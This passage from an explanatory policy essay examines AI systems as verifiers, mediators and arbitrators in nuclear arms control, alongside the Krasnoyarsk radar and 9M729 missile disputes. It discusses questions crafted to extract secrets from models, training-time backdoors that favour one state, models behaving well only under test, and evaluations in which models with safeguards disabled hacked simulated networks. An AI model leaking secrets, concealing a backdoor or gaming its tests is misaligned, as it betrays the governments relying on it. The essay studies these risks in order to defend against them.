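Secure computation would protect the files better, because its guarantees rest on mathematics, but it runs language models very slowly. One method takes about five minutes for each token, a piece of text often shorter than a word, so an answer of 200 tokens would take about 17 hours. Shumailov and colleagues accept weaker guarantees in exchange for speed and the ability to handle ordinary documents. They also found that a small 2024 model was right only 35 per cent of the time when asked whether a network had no two connected points of the same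 colour. It more often wrote a correct program to check this, so a machine could use the model to interpret documents and ordinary code to apply strict rules.

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built a working version with three small open models. In one task, a party submitted a document containing secret names and places, and others asked questions about the rest. When asked questions designed to extract the secrets, two of the unprotected models revealed them every time. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and had another model check each answer and reword any that revealed a secret. This cut leaks to between 1 and 3 per cent of cases, though one model still leaked in 5 per cent when the questions asked for the secret indirectly.

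Those rates may be too optimistic for diplomacy. The model that checked the answers for reworded secrets was the same type as the one that counted the remaining leaks, so both could have overlooked the same leaks. The system also had a list of what was secret, which a government might not be able to write, since what it most wants to hide could be a pattern across hundreds of individually harmless documents. Even at a 1 per cent leak rate, a hostile government that could ask 200 such questions would have an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one secret.

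### What an inspection of the machine can prove

Duddu and He's system runs inside a protected area of a chip that other software on the computer cannot read. The chip can also produce an attestation, evidence of what it is running. The other party first sends a random number. The chip then calculates a short fingerprint of the program, combines it with that number and signs the result with a secret key built into the hardware. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.

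Attestation is a large improvement on a promise, but it leaves several questions open, as do other kinds of inspection.

| What a government inspects | What this can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The rules the program should follow | Whether the machine runs this code, and whether the code has flaws that nobody noticed |
| Attestation from the chip | That the agreed program is running on a genuine chip | Whether the chip's maker is honest, and whether the program works well |
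| A sample of the chips | That those chips match the design | Whether the other chips do, and whether anyone made changes too small to find |
| The numbers that make up the model | That both sides have the same model | What the model will do in a situation nobody has tested |

Duddu and He assume that every party trusts the manufacturer, and their test system used chips from Intel and Nvidia. Both companies are American, so China or Russia could reasonably fear that the US government had influenced the design. Duddu and He also exclude attacks that infer secrets from a chip's physical behaviour, such as its response time. Inspecting the chip may not rule out tampering. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, warn that someone can alter hardware below the level of a single transistor.

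The model is the hardest part to inspect. Kütt and Glaser chose a processor with about 4,000 transistors so that people could understand all of it, while even Duddu and He's small models contain at least 7 billion numbers. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently. AI has no comparable measurements, and the methods researchers are still developing to interpret the inner workings of models do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

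A government needs a copy of the model to check it fully, but it can also use that copy to rehearse false stories. Keeping the model secret would make this harder, but both governments would then have to trust whoever held it.

### What a hostile state could corrupt

A state may be able to cheat without touching the machine during the audit, for example by interfering with the model's training so that it behaves normally in almost every case but favours that state in a few. Neither side can rule this out by reading the model's weights.

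One protection is to avoid relying on either side's work alone. Each country might suspect a hidden weakness in a hash function (a formula that produces digital fingerprints) that the other had designed. The protocol in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) therefore combines hash functions and remains secure as long as one of them is sound.

Governments could treat AI auditors similarly. Suppose A and B each supply an auditor, and both auditors read A's files inside the same sealed machine. The machine reports compliance or a breach only if both auditors reach that conclusion. Otherwise, the matter goes to human officials. A could not clear itself by corrupting its own auditor, and B could not use its auditor to invent a breach, though either could cause a deadlock. But the two auditors might learn from much the same public text and make the same mistakes.

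A state can also corrupt the material the auditor reads rather than the auditor itself. The investigator Dekens describes in *Evidence Poisoning* how false material spreads through public sources. Someone posts a fake screenshot, other accounts repost it, a low-quality website writes an article about it, and an AI tool summarises these as several sources reporting the same thing. The previous section's calculation, in which a second independent sensor meant that most alarms were real, would be badly wrong here because the reports all come from one source. The material can also be genuine but misdescribed, such as a real video of a military convoy from another year.

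Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt* warns that generative AI makes fabrication easier and detection harder. An auditor should therefore trace each claim back to where it first appeared and count origins rather than repetitions. Warning signs include a sudden burst of similar reports from new accounts, and a serious accusation that appears only in public sources when a government's own satellites should have detected some trace of it.

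The watched state has even more control over the files it submits. It can leave out incriminating records or fabricate a complete set, and AI makes convincing forgeries easier to make. A cryptographic commitment gives some protection: at the start of the treaty, the state hands over a fingerprint of its records, which reveals nothing about them but lets the other side detect any later change. But if the records were false from the start, the fingerprint will match the false version. Forethought suggests building a system that tries to distinguish a real organisation's data from a counterfeit, and measuring how often it succeeds.

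### Persuading the people who rely on the machine

An AI go-between that talks to officials could also influence their judgement. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. On British policy questions, AI shifted people's opinions 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. Debaters who then trained against the AI were still 4.1 points behind. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

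The AI's advantage over trained debaters seems to come from how much information it can supply quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters. Two governments could easily put the same limits on a shared AI mediator.

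The participants in these experiments were members of the public who talked for about 15 minutes. A negotiator with instructions and a team of advisers may be harder to persuade. But talks can last for months, and a corrupted mediator would need to win only a few important points.

Checking an AI mediator's facts would not be enough, because it could sway negotiators with accurate claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7 per cent of a chatbot's claims passed an accuracy test, and it still changed people's minds. It persuaded them less when they knew it was meant to persuade. A corrupted mediator would not disclose that purpose, so governments should warn their own officials to treat its advice as advocacy. They could also use a second model, under their own control, to argue the opposite case.

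### Breaking in

A machine that holds both governments' secrets is an obvious target for hackers, and AI has made breaking into computer networks much easier. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute, the British government body that evaluates advanced AI, reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had built the network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in.

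Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The network had no security team on watch, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The testers had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the model from helping with attacks.

A real network could be harder to enter, given the missing defenders and the head start. The missing safeguards are less reassuring, because an intelligence service with its own models would not need to leave any in place. The safest response is to keep the machine off every network and have officials from both sides carry data to it by hand. This would be impractical for continuous monitoring, but it would suit an auditing system that examines evidence a few times a year. People with access to the machine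 could still tamper with it, so both sides would have to guard it.

### An acceptance test

Two governments could adapt the Los Alamos procedure into a series of tests to run before they rely on a shared machine. They should agree on what counts as failure before they start, since afterwards each will be tempted to excuse the errors that help it. The thresholds below are only examples.

| Test | What the two sides do | Possible threshold |
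|---|---|---|
| Compare builds | Each side separately builds the program from the agreed code, then compares its fingerprint with the other's | Any unexplained difference is a failure |
| Joint red team | Specialists from both countries try to break into a copy, change its findings or extract its data | No successful attack |
| Planted evidence | Each side mixes forged records with real ones, some hiding a breach and some inventing one | The machine misses at most 5 per cent of the breaches and wrongly reports at most 1 per cent of innocent cases |
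| Leak test | One side hides invented secrets in its files, and the other tries to recover them from the machine's answers | The other side does no better than guessing |
| Fallback drill | Someone switches off the machine without warning | Officials on both sides are in contact within an hour |

Comparing builds works well for ordinary software. For the model, the two sides can check that they have the same file, but this does not tell them what happened in training. They could also run the same cases on machines in their own countries. If the answers differ even with all randomness turned off, one of the machines may not be running the agreed program.

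The leak test can be a simple game. Before each round, A secretly puts one of two invented missile numbers in its files. B sees everything that leaves the machine and guesses which number A chose. If nothing leaks, B should be right about half the time. In 100 rounds, B would get 65 or more right by luck only about 0.2 per cent of the time, so that score would be strong evidence of a leak. A small leak is much harder to find. If the number leaked in 3 per cent of rounds, B would be right 51.5 per cent of the time, and the two sides would need thousands of rounds to detect the leak.

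The two sides can use a similar calculation to decide how many attacks the machine should survive. If it resists 300 out of 300 varied attacks, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate against attacks of that kind is below 1 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 attacks. If the red team succeeds even once, the process should stop until both sides understand how it happened.

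If the machine fails a test, loses a seal or produces contradictory findings, officials must be able to continue without it, which they could do through a hotline or a joint commission like the one under New START. A state that expects a damaging finding has a reason to sabotage the machine, so the agreement should still require that state to answer the outstanding questions through the human channel. Marleau and colleagues raise the related possibility that a host might deliberately fail a test in a warhead inspection, as a threat or to keep others guessing about its weapons.

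### What a pass would leave unproved

A machine could pass every test because one side held back its best attack. If A's specialists discover a flaw, A can report it and lose the advantage, or say nothing and exploit it after the treaty takes effect. The joint red team cannot prevent this. MacArthur and colleagues expect some restraint because the host in one inspection will be the inspector in another, but a flaw that only one side knows about weakens that argument. A government would therefore learn most from its own private attacks on the copy it took home.

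The model might also behave well only during tests. Mixing test cases into real audits would make this harder, as long as only a few people on each side knew which cases were false. Those people would have to withdraw the false cases before anyone acted on them.

A pass also wouldn't show that the watched state had handed over everything. An audit can be flawless and still start from something false, like the zero-knowledge test with an empty container as its reference. The other government would need separate evidence, such as satellite images or inspections, to find a laboratory missing from the files.

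Finally, passing a red-team test shows only how the machine performed against the attackers available at the time. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported for the first time that a model had taken over its simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. By December two models had beaten the institute's hardened simulation, which the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. Two governments that approved a machine in April would have had to test it again before the end of the year, using the newest models as attackers.

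## Ruling on a breach and enforcing the penalty

Two governments may trust the machine that reports a breach and still have no plan for responding to one. In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published the article "After Detection—What?". He argued that good inspections would not stop a state from cheating if it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the other side's reaction, as Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

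How the other side reacts depends on four decisions:

- What happened?
- Does it break the text of the treaty?
- Does it matter for security?
- What should the injured side do about it?

A government can be sure of the facts and the law and still be unable to agree on a response, as the United States found in the 1980s.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned nationwide defences against missiles. Such a defence would need large radars that take years to build, so the treaty restricted those too. Nitze and Timbie's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* quotes the rule that a country could deploy new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outward.

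In July 1983 the United States detected a radar 22 storeys tall near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 450 miles from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The two countries had created the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss compliance. According to *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985), the American commissioner there asked the Soviet side to stop building until the two sides had resolved the question. His Soviet counterpart refused and said the radar would track spacecraft. The American replied that it was in the wrong place to follow Soviet launches or landings, and that it filled a gap in the Soviet early-warning network.

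Both sides agreed that the radar existed and where it was, but disagreed about its purpose. The treaty's negotiators had not settled how to tell a space-tracking radar from an early-warning one. American diplomats later wrote in the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* that this omission had given Moscow its "cover story".

The radar's military importance was harder to judge. The Pentagon saw it as a possible first step towards a nationwide defence. The CIA agreed that it broke the treaty, but Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, reports that intelligence analysts disagreed about its military value, partly because a large fixed radar is easy to attack. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, consider it unsuitable for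 directing a missile defence. They add that the accusation helped President Reagan justify his own planned missile defence, which was also incompatible with the treaty.

Soviet officials knew they were in the wrong, and Katayev (1986) wrote in an internal note of December 1986 that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inward. In public, Moscow continued to deny the violation and let three American congressmen visit the site in September 1987. They found shoddy construction and said the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). The visit did not change the Reagan administration's position. That November, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, by Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues (1987), suggested mothballing the radar if the Americans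 did the same with two of theirs, in Greenland and Britain. As a last resort, the Soviet Union could dismantle the equipment if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years.

The Reagan administration could not decide what to do either. In July 1988 Colin Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, told him in *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue* that his advisers were split over whether to declare a "material breach", a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Declaring one would have let the United States suspend some or all of the treaty. Most advisers thought the radar qualified, but no agency had proposed suspending anything, and the government had no military response it wanted to make. Some feared that declaring a material breach and then doing nothing would look weak.

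Later that month a Soviet negotiator offered to dismantle the radar but still denied any violation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The Americans found the conditions unacceptable. In their *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), they reserved the right to declare a material breach and said they could not conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood. Nitze and Timbie worked out that, to correct the violation, the Soviet Union would have to demolish both antennas and their buildings but might keep the power supply.

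The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted a new treaty, and in September 1989 he agreed to dismantle the radar. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had signed the 1987 paper. In October, more than six years after the station was discovered, Shevardnadze told parliament that it was "an open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

### The 9M729 missile

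The INF Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres but allowed them on ships and aircraft. Its inspections ended in 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the United States had noticed suspicious Russian activity by 2008. It raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and in July 2014 publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty.

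The alleged violation involved two kinds of test. Russia launched a cruise missile from a fixed launcher and flew it well over 500 kilometres, which was legal if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. It also launched a missile from a mobile launcher and flew it less than 500 kilometres, which did not break the range limit. If both tests used the same missile, Russia had built a banned weapon. Russia apparently maintained that the missiles were different.

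The United States gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved. But Podvig and Woolf report that it shared its evidence that the missiles were identical only with some NATO allies. It did not publicly identify the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017. Russia denied until 2017 that the 9M729 existed, and American officials raised the issue more than thirty times, according to an account of the American case in The Moscow Times (2019).

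Few of those discussions took place in the treaty's own forum, the Special Verification Commission. Either side could call a meeting, as Reif (2016) notes in *U.S. to Press Russia on INF Dispute*, but the commission's November 2016 session was its first in 13 years, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes*. Neither that meeting nor a second in December 2017 made progress.

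The United States then put pressure on Russia. In December 2017 it began research the treaty allowed on its own ground-launched missile, and announced economic measures against the companies that made the 9M729. It would drop both if Russia returned to compliance. Russia did not, and it had its own complaints, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

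In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate its range if the United States showed that the launchers could not be converted. The Americans refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile. Russia then showed foreign observers a launcher and a separate missile container, but SIPRI notes that it was unclear whether either held a 9M729. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February, and the treaty ended six months later.

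### What the commissions contributed

Neither commission could impose a ruling. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)*, the two countries had expected problems and wanted a permanent body to deal with them. In the Krasnoyarsk case, it helped them reach a shared understanding of the facts. Podvig and Woolf think the lack of such an understanding made the 9M729 dispute harder to resolve, though they give more weight to politics. By 2019 neither government was committed enough to the INF Treaty to save it.

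A commission works best when both sides want to avoid a quarrel. The START treaty of 1991 did not let a country put more warheads on an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new missile, the RS-24. A new type was supposed to look different so that inspectors could recognise it, but the RS-24 looked like the Topol-M. The treaty's commission therefore agreed that Russia would attach a red-painted box to the RS-24's container.

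The red box let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed, which arguably mattered more than one badly placed radar. Yet the United States never treated the red box as a violation. An arbitrator that applied the text strictly would probably have ruled against Russia and spoiled the compromise.

### An AI arbitrator

Forethought has sketched an AI arbitrator for contracts and online marketplaces. Before the parties sign, the system picks out the main terms and asks them to confirm its interpretation. If a dispute arises, each side submits evidence through a private channel. The system requests any missing evidence and simulates a debate between reasonable points of view. It then issues a ruling with its reasons, the precedents and, where useful, how different facts would have changed the result.

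Some penalties are automatic. The system can release money that a third party has held in escrow since the agreement began. Penalties grow if the loser does not comply, and a party that submits evidence very likely to be fraudulent pays a little extra. Either party can pay for a deeper automated review, then for human auditors, and finally go to court.

The table applies this to the four decisions in an arms control dispute.

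| Decision | What the AI could do | Where it would struggle |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Examine both sides' secret evidence without passing it on | The evidence may be false or incomplete |
| Whether it breaks the text | Apply the agreed definitions and explain the result | The text may not cover the case |
| Whether it matters | Estimate effects, such as lost warning time | Governments differ on how much risk to accept |
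| What to do | Choose from remedies agreed in advance | A breach may be worth tolerating to save a larger deal |

A private channel might have helped with the 9M729, because the United States could have given the AI its evidence that the two missiles were identical without revealing its intelligence sources to Russia. But Russia would have had to accept a finding based on its accuser's evidence without being able to see or challenge it. Forethought also acknowledges that current systems lack a way to weigh conflicting digital evidence about events in the real world. The most useful ruling might have been that the evidence was insufficient and that Russia should let inspectors measure the missile.

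An AI arbitrator is better suited to interpreting a treaty's text, particularly before anyone signs it. Had one existed in 1972, negotiators could have asked it how the ABM Treaty applied to various hypothetical radars, including one located deep inside a country and described by its owner as a satellite tracker. The answers would have exposed the gap that the Soviet Union later used.

States would still need a reason to obey a ruling. Forethought says that rulings are useful only if courts enforce them or the contract enforces itself, and no court can force a nuclear power to dismantle a radar. Soviet leaders would have learned nothing from a ruling on the Krasnoyarsk radar that Katayev had not already written in 1986. They gave up the radar when a new treaty became worth more to them.

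A ruling could put more pressure on a country that refuses to comply by persuading other countries to join the response. Roberts writes that many American allies came to doubt Washington's evidence, for example after it failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxic weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. A finding from a source the allies trusted more might have been more persuasive. Roberts also suspects that some governments argue about evidence because arguing is easier than imposing penalties, and a better arbitrator would not change that. A leader might also find it easier to give way to a neutral finding than to a rival, as Sebenius observed of computer models.

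An AI arbitrator would first need a record of good judgement. Forethought suggests running one alongside ordinary arbitration while people make the decision. Governments could do this with the minor disputes that reach a consultative commission. Famous old cases would be a poor test, because their outcomes are probably in a language model's training data.

### How large the penalty must be

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), written for the research organisation RAND, Iklé argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh the gain. If d is the chance of detection, r the chance that the other side responds, P the penalty and G the gain from cheating, cheating does not pay when

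d × r × P > G

Suppose inspectors have a 62 per cent chance of finding a violation, as in the example with 18 inspections. If there is a 50 per cent chance of a response, the penalty must exceed 3.2 times the gain. If a response is certain, it need only exceed 1.6 times the gain. With 51 inspections, a 95 per cent chance of detection and a 50 per cent chance of a response, the penalty would have to exceed 2.1 times the gain. Making the response certain would therefore help more than almost tripling the number of inspections.

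The penalty in this formula includes the loss of whatever the state gained by cheating. Iklé called a response "restorative" if it only returned the military balance to what it would have been without the treaty. Such a response is too weak to deter, because a state could gain by cheating and would be no worse off if caught. In the example with a 50 per cent chance of a response, the injured side would have to cancel the gain and impose a further loss 2.2 times as large as that gain.

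Iklé thought that deterrence required the injured state to rearm beyond the old balance, at its own expense and at the risk of an arms race. A cheat may reasonably doubt that the injured state will rearm like this. Schneider (2026) argues in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* that under limits without verification Russia could cheat "with little risk of consequences" while the United States complied. If the chance of a response were only 10 per cent, the penalty would have to be 16 times the gain to deter cheating, even with inspections as good as those in the example.

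A response may be even less likely when a treaty has many members, because most violations threaten only a few of them. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, as did East Asian countries in Iraq's.

### When the penalty is automatic

Software could guarantee a response by imposing the penalty whenever the monitoring system raised an alarm. But if only 9 per cent of alarms indicate real breaches, as in the earlier calculation, most penalties would fall on innocent states.

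False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects punishment anyway has less reason to comply. Suppose a single alarm triggers sanctions against a country with 100 monitored sites. With the earlier error rates (95 per cent of violations caught, 1 per cent of innocent sites flagged), a country that complies at every site has a 63 per cent chance of triggering the sanctions. Cheating at one site raises that chance to 98 per cent, an increase of only 35 percentage points, so the penalty must be 2.9 times the gain to deter cheating. Without false alarms, it would need to be only slightly more than the gain.

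Automatic penalties would also give a hostile state a reason to fake the evidence that triggers them. Military penalties would be more dangerous, because an innocent country hit by one would see it as an unprovoked breach by its rival, and its own software might respond in kind before officials on either side had spoken. An AI that controlled weapons could carry out such a penalty without anyone's consent.

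### Between a vote and a trigger

A safer treaty could let each alarm automatically give the other side the right to an inspection, without automatically triggering the penalty. If inspectors confirmed 90 per cent of real violations and wrongly condemned 1 per cent of innocent cases, the 109 alarms in the earlier example would lead to about ten findings of a breach, nine of them correct. Blocking an inspection would itself be a breach, and one much easier to prove than the suspected violation. But inspections expose secrets, so the treaty would need to limit how many could take place each year. Even then, a rival might use alarms as an excuse to visit sensitive bases.

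Escrow suits smaller breaches. Each government would deposit money in a third country, and a ruling against it would release some of that money to the other side. If a breach were worth $1 billion to the offender, the chance of detection were 62 per cent and payment were certain, the penalty would have to exceed $1.6 billion to deter it. Escrow could deter late notifications or missing records, but no realistic deposit would outweigh lasting military dominance. Both governments would also have to trust the country holding the money not to freeze it for its own reasons. Releasing the deposit in stages would leave a government with something to lose after its first offence.

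Sanctions can also return unless a vote stops them. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Britain, France and Germany filed a complaint in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China disputed that the move was legal.

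When sanctions take effect by default, a violator's friends must win a vote to stop them, rather than just block a vote to impose them. If this raised the chance of a response from 50 to 90 per cent, the necessary penalty in the earlier example would fall from 3.2 to 1.8 times the gain. But a single accuser with weak evidence could then punish an innocent state. The treaty could reduce this risk by starting the countdown to sanctions only after an inspection or an arbitrator had found a breach.

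Two great powers have no outside body whose vote both would accept. They could instead agree that 60 days after a finding of breach, the injured side may exceed the treaty's limits by as much as the other side has, unless both governments choose to keep talking. By Iklé's reasoning, restoring the balance alone would not deter a determined cheat. But if the finding were mistaken, this remedy would harm an innocent state much less than automatic sanctions would.
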